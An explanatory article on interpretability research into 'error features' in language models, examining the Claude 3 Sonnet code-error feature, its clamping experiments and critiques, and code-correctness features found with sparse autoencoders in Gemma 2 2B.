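# Error-detection features in language models and whether they span code, arithmetic and prose

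## What an error feature is and how a sparse dictionary finds one

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers, which researchers call error features, track mistakes in the text. An error feature becomes active when the model processes, say, a misspelled variable name or a function call that will fail, and it stays at zero on most other text. To find one, researchers usually train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into many simpler parts, and then look for parts that respond to errors. The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. The feature fires on bugs in several programming languages, but it did not fire on a misspelling in an English sentence.

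How useful error features are for monitoring depends partly on how general they are. A model might mark every kind of error, from a bug to a wrong sum to a false claim in an essay, with a single internal signal. A developer could then monitor that one signal to detect errors in any task. Or the model might have a separate detector for each kind of error, in which case an alarm based on the code detector would miss errors in prose.

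### Features as directions

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The text comes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position the model holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

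Since layers pass information by adding vectors to the stream, a direction is a natural unit of meaning. One layer can encode "this variable has no definition" by adding some amount of a particular vector, and a later layer can read this by measuring how far the stream points along that vector. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. A good deal of evidence supports it, though some concepts seem to need several directions at once.

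Single neurons tend to mix topics, which makes them poor candidates for features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. These directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. Recovering them requires a sparse dictionary, which lists more directions than the activation vector has entries and allows only a few to be active at once.

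### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary from examples. It has two halves. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder computes one number for each feature *i* from the activation vector *x*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The dot product eᵢ · x measures how far the activation points along the feature's encoder vector eᵢ. A negative bias bᵢ acts as a threshold. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature's value is either zero (off) or positive (active).

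The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. The rebuilt activation is b plus the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with a single direction and an activation at each token.

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

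L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ, which pushes the network to rebuild each activation from few features. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could make the penalty almost zero by shrinking the feature activations and stretching the directions to match. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two newer designs that enforce sparsity in other ways. Top-K SAEs keep only the K largest feature activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off.

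An SAE is trained without any labels for errors, so an error feature appears only if it helps reconstruct the activations using few active features. Not needing labels is the method's main attraction, but it also means the dictionary can miss features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is real activity that the dictionary does not describe, so failing to find a general error feature in an SAE is weak evidence that the model has no such signal.

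As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activation is (2, 1), the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the encoder vector is the same as the direction, and the bias is −0.5. The dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding the bias gives 1.5, which ReLU doesn't change because it is positive, so the feature's value is 1.5. The feature contributes 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the rebuilt activation. The remaining (1.1, −0.2) must come from the constant vector and other features, or it is missing from the rebuilt activation.

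### How a feature gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the feature fires, and read the passages where it fires most strongly. If those passages contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve", a sensible label is "typos", an example from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A typical dictionary has 16,384 or more features, too many for people to read, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

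One language model can describe a feature and another can test the description. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first model writes its description from up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and some weaker ones. The second sees only the description and a new excerpt, and predicts whether the feature fires there. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For error detectors, the positive cases are the faulty ones. A harder version draws its negative cases from text where a feature with a similar direction fires.

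Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade activating passages from 0, where the label is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it fits cleanly. This measures specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. They had much more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. That difficulty matters a great deal for error features, because a label such as "mistakes" may fit every passage in which a feature fires even if the feature misses most mistakes, including every one outside code. There are also no known correct labels to check against. Kim and colleagues point out that different labelling models often produce contradictory labels for the same feature, and that different scoring methods can give conflicting results.

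### Turning a feature up or down

Reading passages shows when a feature fires. To learn what it does, researchers change it and watch the output, which is called steering. Clamping is the kind of steering that fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the part that the SAE rebuilds and the part it misses, set one feature to the chosen value in the first part, and add the second part back unchanged. The later layers then run on the altered vector. They do this at every token position. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write such an update in one line:

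x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

where v is the value the feature should have. Everything apart from this feature's own contribution stays as it was.

In the toy case, suppose the feature's largest value anywhere in the data is 4 and the experimenter clamps it at three times that, so v = 12. The feature's current value is 1.5, so the update adds 10.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.3, 8.4), and the activation moves from (2, 1) to (8.3, 9.4). The encoder gives exactly 12 on this new vector, as it should. Clamping to zero would give (1.1, −0.2), the leftover from before. The experimenter can also clamp to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, to push the activation the opposite way along the direction.

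The new vector is more than five times as long as the old one, which shows how drastic the operation can be. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and found that interesting effects typically required values outside the range seen in data. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The strength can also change the kind of effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its strongest examples, and found that turning it up far enough replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice.

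### Four things that go by the name "error feature"

Much confusion comes from using one name for signals that do different jobs.

An error feature in the strict sense responds to content that is itself flawed. For example, if a function defines `price` and then returns `pirce * 2`, the feature should fire on `pirce` even though the word "error" appears nowhere. It should stay off when the spelling is right. The false sum "7 + 5 = 13" would be a similar case in arithmetic.

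A mention feature fires on words about mistakes, whether or not anything is wrong. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in many open dictionaries, has one from Google's Gemma 3 12B with descriptions generated by four language models. One description is that it detects "mentions of runtime errors", and the others also refer to text about errors and exceptions. If these descriptions are right, it should fire on an error-free manual chapter about handling exceptions. A mention feature is easy to confuse with an error feature because people who find mistakes usually write about them nearby. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took features that looked like detectors of reasoning and inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. Depending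 on the model and data, 45% to 90% of the features fired.

Some features predict an error message that is about to appear. One candidate on Neuronpedia comes from the middle of Gemma 2 9B. The site lists the tokens that the feature's direction makes more likely as the next output, including `ValueError`, `AttributeError` and `TypeError`, which are names Python prints when a program fails. The feature's automated label, "exception handling and error messages in programming contexts", would fit a mention feature equally well, so the label alone doesn't show which kind it is. In code, it is hard to tell a feature that predicts an error message from one that detects a flaw, because a bug in a recorded programming session is often followed by the message it causes. Prose allows a cleaner test because no interpreter prints an error message after a false sentence.

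An own-error signal is information in the activations that predicts that the model's own answer, rather than the text it was given, is or will be wrong. The usual tool for finding it is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from activations. The common type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied a linear probe to the activations of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B at the end of a programming prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length. Since no code existed yet, the probe could not have been detecting a bug, but it may have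 picked up the difficulty of the task.

Even within one task, a flaw in the text and an error by the model can occur separately. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) has a model judge whether a program is correct, and trains separate probes for whether the program is right and whether the verdict is right. When the model correctly identifies a broken program, the program's label is "wrong" and the verdict's label is "right".

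### One concept of error, and two rivals

The one-concept hypothesis holds that a model marks errors of different kinds with one shared internal signal that it also uses. Put as predictions:

1. The signal responds to flaws in code, in arithmetic and in prose.
2. It stays quiet on sound text, and on text that merely talks about mistakes.
3. Changing it changes the model's behaviour in every one of these domains.

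An error feature has to pass all three tests. A mention feature could pass the first if enough examples include someone commenting on the flaw, but it would fail the second. An own-error probe can detect errors very well and still fail the third. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted wrong mathematical reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, but removing the probe's direction while the model worked raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.

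Tracing the model's computation can also provide evidence on the third prediction. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce a layer's computation, so that its features can replace that layer. An attribution graph, built from these features, shows which tokens and features influenced which others in producing one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who developed these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, caution that the replacement may work differently from the real model, so they check their graphs by steering. The graphs also don't show why the model moved information from one token to another.

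One rival to the hypothesis is that models have many unrelated detectors, which seem related only because people use the word "error" for all of them. Even within programming, Templeton and colleagues suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet has many features for different kinds of code error. The other rival is that each domain's error signal has a part common to all domains and a part specific to that domain.

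Researchers usually test whether error detectors are unrelated, share a single signal or are a mixture by measuring transfer, which is how well a detector built on one kind of task works on another without retraining. Unrelated detectors should transfer at about 0.5 AUROC, and a single shared signal should transfer with almost no loss. A mixture should fall in between, and it can transfer better in one direction than the other. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for how the model verifies its own answers scored 0.934 when trained on a sentence-logic task and tested on trivia questions, but only 0.587 in the reverse direction.

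A mixture of shared and domain-specific error signals can easily look like separate detectors. Suppose a code bug shifts the activation by (1, 1, 0) and a flaw in prose shifts it by (1, 0, 1), so that both share the first coordinate. A feature of length 1 pointing along the code shift has a dot product of 1.41 with the code shift and 0.71 with the prose shift. With a bias of −1, it fires at 0.41 on the bug and stays at zero on the prose flaw. Its firing pattern would make it look like a pure code feature, even though half of its response to the bug comes from the coordinate that code and prose share.

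Something similar seems to happen with truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to fiction, but scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on single domains had missed. But steering along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse. If error works the same way, a model could carry a shared error signal but make little use of it.

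## The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known error feature is 1M/1013764, entry number 1,013,764 in the smallest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from March 2024 and is much older than current models.

The team looked for features in computer code because correctness in code can be stated exactly. To search a dictionary of this size, they mostly gave the model a short text involving a concept and looked at which features responded most strongly. A feature found this way is bound to fit the text used to find it, so evidence about what it represents has to come from other texts, and the team tried several for this feature.

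### What makes the feature fire

The starting point was a session in Python's interactive interpreter, where a user types commands after the marker `>>>`:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The function takes two inputs, `left` and `right`, but then adds `left` and `rihgt`, a name that doesn't exist. The feature fires almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. Python prints no error at that point, because it looks up the names inside a function only when the function runs. The error message can't appear until after `add(1, 2)`, several tokens after the feature becomes active.

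To check whether the feature was specific to Python, the team repeated the mistake in C and in Scheme, whose notation looks very different from Python's (the sum becomes `(+ left rihgt)`). The feature fired in both. Such breadth seems unusual. Features for basic elements of Python code carried over to some extent to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues name the code error feature as the only concrete example they had found of a feature spanning many languages.

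To check whether the feature responded only to misspelt names in code, the team tested it on two sessions that contain no misspelling, and it fired on both. One session evaluates `1 / 0` in Python. The other defines a function that prints a message *n* times, then calls `repeat("hello", -1)` to print "hello" minus one times.

The team then read passages where the feature was active, taken from a large text collection. They found array overflows, where a program reads or writes past the end of a list, and attempts to write to a null pointer, an address that points at nothing. Some programs added a string to a whole number, or passed a string to a function that needs a number. Others asserted something plainly false, such as `1==2`, or stopped with a nonzero exit code, which signals failure to the operating system. The team concluded that the feature represents many kinds of code errors.

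Templeton and colleagues printed eight excerpts from the twenty texts that activate the feature most. One defines a function called `thisFunctionCrashes`. Another opens a page at `wrong.host.badssl.com`, part of a website for testing how software handles bad security certificates. Others import a module called `notAValidPythonModule`, call a method named `hahahaICrash`, divide by zero inside a macro, or write the value `0xDEAD` to a null pointer. A script pasted into a chat room contains `exit 1`, and a friendly sign-off ends with `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`, a loop that never stops.

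At least five of the eight excerpts include words such as "crash", "wrong", "error" or "not a valid", so on these examples alone, 1M/1013764 could be a feature that responds only to mentions of errors. The hand-written tests make that unlikely, because `left + rihgt`, `1 / 0` and `repeat("hello", -1)` contain no such words. But the team did not report results for working code full of these words, such as a sound function called `log_crash`, so the feature may well respond to both errors and words about errors.

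### The same misspelling in English

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that the feature does not fire on typos in ordinary English writing, even though the standard example of what it detects is a misspelt word. The only such test it prints is a request for help with walking directions, which includes the words "turn left, walk two blocks, turn rihgt". The paper concludes that the feature is not a general typo detector.

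This is a clear but narrow failure for the one-concept hypothesis, at least if 1M/1013764 is supposed to be the shared signal. A misspelling that would stop a program does no harm in walking directions. A false statement or a contradiction would be a more serious fault in prose, but the team reports no test of either, or of plain arithmetic. The nearest cases to arithmetic are false equations such as `1==2` inside code.

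The two texts also differ in format. The buggy code appears in raw terminal sessions, while the directions appear in a chat between a human and the assistant. The dictionary's training data contained no such chats, so the format could in principle be part of the reason the feature doesn't activate on the directions. A cleaner comparison would put the buggy function in a chat and the misspelt directions in an ordinary document.

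Renaming the Python function's input to `rihgt` as well would help test the role of spelling, because the two names would then match and the program would run. The feature should still fire on this version if it detects typos in code, but not if it detects bugs. The result for `1 / 0`, which contains no typo, already suggests that the feature isn't responding to spelling.

### Three clamping experiments

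This evidence doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function. For two short prompts, neither about code, they compared how strongly each feature fired with how much the output changed when they switched it off. The correlation was only about 0.12, so how strongly a feature fires is a poor predictor of how much it affects the output.

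They therefore clamped the feature. Let *m* be the largest activation the feature reached in the dictionary's training data, and let *d* be its direction. The feature's value should be about zero on sound code, so clamping it at three times its maximum adds 3*m* × *d* to the residual stream. On a token where a bug has raised the feature to *m*, clamping it at −5 times its maximum subtracts 6*m* × *d*.

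The team applied this clamp at every token, including the version notice at the top of the session, the lines without errors, and each token the model wrote, so the clamp gave the model no information about where a bug might be. The team suspects that steering usually needs values this far outside the normal range because it changes one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features are active together.

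The positive clamp experiment used a session with the bug removed, so that `add` returns `left + right` and `add(1, 2)` should give 3. With the feature at three times its maximum, the model instead wrote an error report ending with `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'`, which would mean that Python cannot add two whole numbers. The report also referred to a file called `add.py` in a documents folder, although the user had typed the function straight into the interpreter.

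The team tested the negative clamp on the earlier session with the misspelling. Without any clamp, the model predicted what Python would print, a `NameError` for the undefined name `rihgt`. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model wrote 3, which the function would have returned without the bug.

In the last experiment, the team added another `>>>` to the end of the buggy session, as if the interpreter were waiting for a new command, and again clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum. The model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly, then called it. Templeton and colleagues call this result somewhat delicate because it depends on details of the prompt, but they still take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

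That may be right, but the comparison is incomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the retyped function with the `NameError` from the earlier experiment, so the two outputs differ in both the clamp and the extra `>>>`. People who get no result from a function often type it again, and a model trained on their sessions might do the same without any clamp.

The negative experiments also push the feature too far, to −5 times its maximum. This shows that the direction can override the model's response to a bug, but not that the model relies on the feature to detect one. Setting the feature to zero would test that, because it would remove only the feature's own contribution. If the model then failed to predict the `NameError`, it relies on this feature to detect the bug. If it still predicted the error, other features must carry the information too. The team ran tests of this kind on other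 features but reports none for this one.

There is some evidence that the direction itself is special. For seven concepts, including code errors, the team also built a simpler steering vector. They took the model's average activation at the end of one or two examples of the concept, subtracted the average for examples without it, and added multiples of the difference to the activations. This worked about as well as the feature for two of the concepts. For code errors and the other four, only the feature produced useful changes. The team expects that larger sets of examples might close the gap.

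"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports steering 1M/1013764 only on code. Its safety discussion mentions the feature again, alongside features for security holes and backdoors, but the only effect it describes there is the same one: the model treats correct code as though it will throw an exception. The paper does not report what happens when the feature is set to three times its maximum while the model reads an essay or a sum written in words. If the feature represented errors in general, the model might start finding mistakes in a sound essay.

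Turning up the feature for security holes to five times its maximum activation made the model write a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. The team reports no case in which turning up the code error feature, 1M/1013764, made the model write buggy code.

### Is the code wrong, or is an error message coming?

Most of these results are consistent with the feature representing either "this code is wrong" or "an error message comes next". A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a feature that predicts error messages would help with this task.

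The invented `TypeError` favours the message reading. If the clamp had made the model treat the code as flawed, one might expect the error report to name a plausible flaw, such as an undefined variable. Instead, the model filled in a stock message with the true types of the two inputs, so the message reported an error in an operation that Python routinely performs. The imaginary file also looks like part of a typical error report. This is not strong evidence, however, because the function had no flaw, and a model that treated it as flawed would also have had to invent one.

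The top examples also support the message reading. When a programmer writes `thisFunctionCrashes` to show what a crash looks like, the code does what its author wants, and an error message follows. In the printed excerpt, `stdin:` follows the function call and is the start of such a message. The message reading also explains why the feature does not respond to "turn rihgt", because no interpreter prints an error after a misspelling in walking directions. The flaw reading can explain this only with the extra assumption that the feature is limited to flaws in code.

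The call `repeat("hello", -1)` is evidence on the other side. In the team's function, Python treats a negative count like zero, so the call prints nothing and raises no error. A feature that forecasts error messages should not activate here, unless the model wrongly expected a message. That is quite possible, since many functions reject negative numbers, and the team does not report what the model predicted after this call.

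The retyped function also favours the flaw reading. Suppressing a forecast of error messages would make such messages less likely, but it would not particularly favour a corrected spelling, since many other commands could follow `>>>`. The correction suggests that pushing the direction backwards makes correct code more likely. However, language models often repeat earlier text, and `right` is far more common than `rihgt`, so a model that was only repeating the function might have fixed the spelling anyway.

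The experiment in which the model wrote 3 does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the model would write 3 either if it no longer treated the code as flawed or if it no longer expected an error message.

| Text | Is it wrong? | Does an error message follow? | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left + rihgt`, then a call to the function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `1 / 0` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
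| `repeat("hello", -1)` | Arguably | No | Yes |
| `thisFunctionCrashes`, then a call to it | No, it crashes on purpose | Yes | Yes |
| `exit 1` in a script | No | Usually not | Yes |
| "turn rihgt" in English directions | Yes | No | No |
| A function called `add` that returns `left - right` | Yes | No | Not reported |

The feature seems best described as marking code that will fail when it runs. This covers deliberate crashes and nonzero exit codes, which aren't mistakes, as well as failures that produce no message. It would also explain why the feature doesn't activate on walking directions, which aren't run as code. But this description rests on a handful of examples, and it explains the retyped function no better than the idea that the feature marks flaws.

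A proper experiment needs wrong code that produces no error message and correct code that produces one. The subtraction in the last row of the table is wrong, but it runs and prints an ordinary number. Test code that deliberately raises an exception without catching it is correct, but it prints an error message. If the feature marks flaws, it should fire on the subtraction and not on the deliberate exception. If it marks code that leads to an error message, or code that will fail, it should do the reverse. Programs that fail without printing anything could distinguish these last two possibilities. Any such experiment would need many examples and a check that the model can spot the flaw at all, since otherwise the feature's failure to fire would be weak evidence.

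Steering could also help determine whether the feature represents a flaw in the code or an upcoming error message. An experimenter could clamp the feature at three times its maximum while the model processes a correct function, then ask in plain English whether the function has a bug. If the feature represents a flaw, the model should answer yes. The clamp should affect the answer much less if the feature represents an error message, because an error message is an unlikely reply to a question. Another test could clamp the feature only on the tokens of the function's definition. If an error message still followed the call, the model would have to be carrying information about the function forward. If the effect required a clamp on the last token before the output, the feature would look more like a prediction of the next line.

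### What the study did not measure

Templeton and colleagues wrote the test cases by hand, except for the passages they found in the text collection. They report no error rates, so it is unknown what share of bugs activate the feature or how often it activates on correct programs. For four simpler features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they had a larger model grade how well the text matched the label on roughly 1,000 activations each, but they report no such grades for the code error feature. The clamping evidence consists of one printed output for each of three short sessions, and the general doubts about steering also apply to it.

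Stephen Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, complained that the study as a whole offered "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". (A streetlight demo uses cases chosen because they are easy to study.) Casper considered this work useful for science, but not yet evidence that sparse autoencoders help diagnose and fix problems in models. The criticism seems fair for 1M/1013764. Templeton and colleagues are also more careful than many retellings of their work, and state that the study does not show that any of the features is useful for safety.

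The researchers do not claim that this feature covers every bug, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of code error. Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the dictionary of about 1 million features became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Since 1M/1013764 comes from the smallest dictionary, a larger one might divide it into features for undefined names, wrong types and so on. The researchers do not report whether this happens.

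The feature's breadth may be partly a product of the method. Each feature in a small dictionary has to cover many situations, and it may merge signals that are separate in the model. So even within code, one broad feature does not prove that the model has a single signal for errors.

It's also unclear how reliably the method finds the same features twice. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi (2024) checked 22 other features that the team had listed as relevant to safety in the smallest dictionary. He found related features in the largest dictionary's list for only 7 of them. A commenter objected that the published lists were probably incomplete, and bet that a full search would find more matches. The count may therefore be too low, but it gives some reason not to treat the presence or absence of a particular feature as a firm fact about the model.

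### Weak activations and the name "code error"

Aizi mainly objects that a feature is named for its strongest activations, while most of its activations are much weaker. Using the published graph for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Aizi estimated by eye that fewer than 10% of its activations were strong enough for the name to fit. The larger model graded a typical text where the feature was active as "irrelevant". Aizi compared this to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes an extreme case and misses what water usually does.

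Aizi then applied the point to the code error feature. According to Aizi, shutting a system down whenever the feature fires would cause too many false alarms, because it fires on many things that aren't code errors. A developer could react only to strong activations, but would then miss some real errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, strongly on 100 that are all real bugs and weakly on 900, of which 90 are real bugs. An alarm triggered by any activation would be right only 19% of the time, while limiting it to strong activations would eliminate the false alarms but miss 90 of the 190 bugs.

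This worry is reasonable, but Aizi is extrapolating from the graph for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The study contains no such graph for code errors, so the real numbers could be better or worse than for the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues agree that their features become less specific as activation weakens. They offer several explanations. Activation strength might reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present. Weak activations might represent related ideas, as when the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to other San Francisco landmarks. The dictionary might separate features imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength. They are not very concerned, because they expect very weak activations to mean little and the strongest activations to affect the model's behaviour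 most. They also found that setting activations below some threshold to zero can make a feature more specific without making the dictionary's reconstructions much worse.

A weak activation of the error feature may reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the code has a bug, in which case a developer could treat it as a mild warning. It may instead be noise caused by interference between feature directions. Researchers could test this by collecting code at each level of activation and checking how much of it contains a bug.

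A co-author of Aizi's defended the team in the comments on practical grounds, arguing that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter also raised the possibility that information about code errors is spread across the weak activations of other features, but took the negative clamp as evidence against it, since the model ignored the bug once the team had suppressed this one feature. That conclusion is doubtful, because clamping the feature to −5 times its maximum can overwhelm any information about the bug that other features carry.

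More recent work supports Aizi's general point. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the study's basic steps on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using dictionaries that others had trained. They could find and steer features in simple cases, but the features' labels were often misleading. A feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", and so to "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

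The code error feature is unlikely to be responding only to a shared string of letters, as in the "coffin" case, because a misspelt variable, a division by zero and a call with −1 have no such string in common. The more likely problem is that its label doesn't distinguish it from similar features. Ronge and colleagues found five features in a single layer with labels about coffee, and wrote phrases to match each label. The phrases mostly failed to tell the features apart, since a feature often responded as strongly to phrases written for another. If Claude 3 Sonnet has many features for different kinds of code error, their labels could be just as poor a guide to which feature responds to which bug.

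Outside researchers cannot settle these questions on Claude 3 Sonnet itself because the model is proprietary. Ronge and colleagues had to assume that different models develop similar features, and later searches for features that track whether code is correct have also used open models.

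## Features for faulty code in open models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that track whether a model's code works. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024, and Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its layers. Both are openly available. Tahimic and Cheng read the activations before the model had written any code, so these features are own-error signals, unlike 1M/1013764, which responds to a bug already in the text.

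### Choosing the features

The problems came from MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python exercises. Each prompt contained a description of the task, three test cases and the line `# Solution:`. The model wrote one answer per problem at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next token. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all three tests. The researchers used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for their experiments.

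For each problem, they took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and ran it through the dictionaries for all 26 layers. They discarded any feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text, to remove features for common language patterns. This filter is sensible in a search for code features, but it could also remove the kind of broad error feature that the one-concept hypothesis predicts.

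To find features that predict failure, they gave each remaining feature a t-statistic:

t = (μ_fail − μ_pass) / √(σ²_fail / N_fail + σ²_pass / N_pass)

Here μ is the feature's average activation on prompts that led to failing or passing code, σ is the standard deviation of those activations, and N is the number of prompts in each group. The numerator measures how much more strongly the feature activates before a failure, and the denominator estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. Swapping the two groups gives the score for features that predict success.

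The formula uses averages and standard deviations calculated only from prompts on which the feature is active, but its N counts every prompt. If a feature is active on 10 of 340 failing prompts, the average for that group comes from 10 values while N is 340, which makes the chance variation look almost six times smaller than it is. A rare feature can therefore get a high score from very little data.

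For steering, Tahimic and Cheng wanted features that work more like switches, so they used a separation score that ignores the strength of the activation:

s = f_pass − f_fail

where f is the share of prompts on which the feature is active at all. A perfect switch for correct code would score 1. The best feature scored 0.221, which it could get by being active on, for example, 60% of the prompts that led to working code and 38% of the others.

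The best predictor of failure was a feature in layer 19 with a t-statistic of 5.68, and the best predictor of success was one in layer 16 with 5.09. These are the highest scores among roughly 400,000 candidates. With that many independent features and no real signal, the top score would still be about 4.6, so the results on the held-out problems are much better evidence.

### The always-flag baseline

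Tahimic and Cheng mainly report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

The failure feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, for an F1 of 0.821. The success feature, which targets correct code, had a precision of 0.362 and a recall of 0.828, for an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but have no corresponding representation of correct code. They suggest using the failure feature to flag programs for developers to review.

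However, F1 depends heavily on how common failures are. A detector that ignores the activations and calls every program faulty has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, the share of programs that fail, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Gemma 2 2B passed only 29.9% of the problems, so *p* is 0.701 and this detector's F1 is 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's.

| Feature and model | How common the target is | F1 of always flagging | F1 of the feature |
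|---|---|---|---|
| Failure feature, base model | 70.1% | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| Failure feature, instruction-tuned model | 61.6% | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Success feature, base model | 29.9% | 0.460 | 0.504 |

In the instruction-tuned model, a version of Gemma 2 2B trained further to follow requests, the failure feature beats the baseline by 0.01. In the base model, the success feature beats its own baseline by more than that, so the supposed asymmetry, if it exists, is in the opposite direction.

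The published percentages fit a test set of 388 problems, with 272 failures and 116 successes. On these numbers, the failure feature flagged 268 of the failures but also 113 of the successes, so a developer who used it as an alarm would have to review 98% of all programs. The success feature was active on 96 of the successes and 169 of the failures. Flagging the 123 programs where it was inactive would make a better alarm, since 103 of them (84%) failed, but would miss most failures.

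The AUROC, about 0.6 for both features, is more informative here because it does not depend on the threshold or the failure rate. With 388 problems, a detector with no information would rarely score that high, so the features probably carry a real but weak signal. They may mostly measure how hard the problem looks. In the earlier experiment on Qwen3-4B, prompt length alone did slightly better than these features. That comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but Tahimic and Cheng do not compare their features with prompt length or any other simple measure of difficulty.

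That leaves little support for the claim that the model contains an anomaly detector. The claim rests partly on the tokens that the failure feature's direction makes more likely, such as "None", "none" and a Japanese word for "nothing", which Tahimic and Cheng treat as signs of irregular code. But these tokens show what the direction pushes the model to write, which may differ from what activates the feature. The experiment also reads the feature right after `# Solution:`, when there is no code that could be irregular.

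Raising the temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. As Tahimic and Cheng raised it from 0 to 1.4, the failure feature's F1 climbed from 0.821 to 0.986. They explain this by saying that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is. A simpler explanation is that F1 changed because the number of wrong answers changed. Temperature affects only the tokens that the model writes after the prompt, so the activations at the end of the prompt are the same at every temperature, and with a fixed threshold the feature flags the same problems each time.

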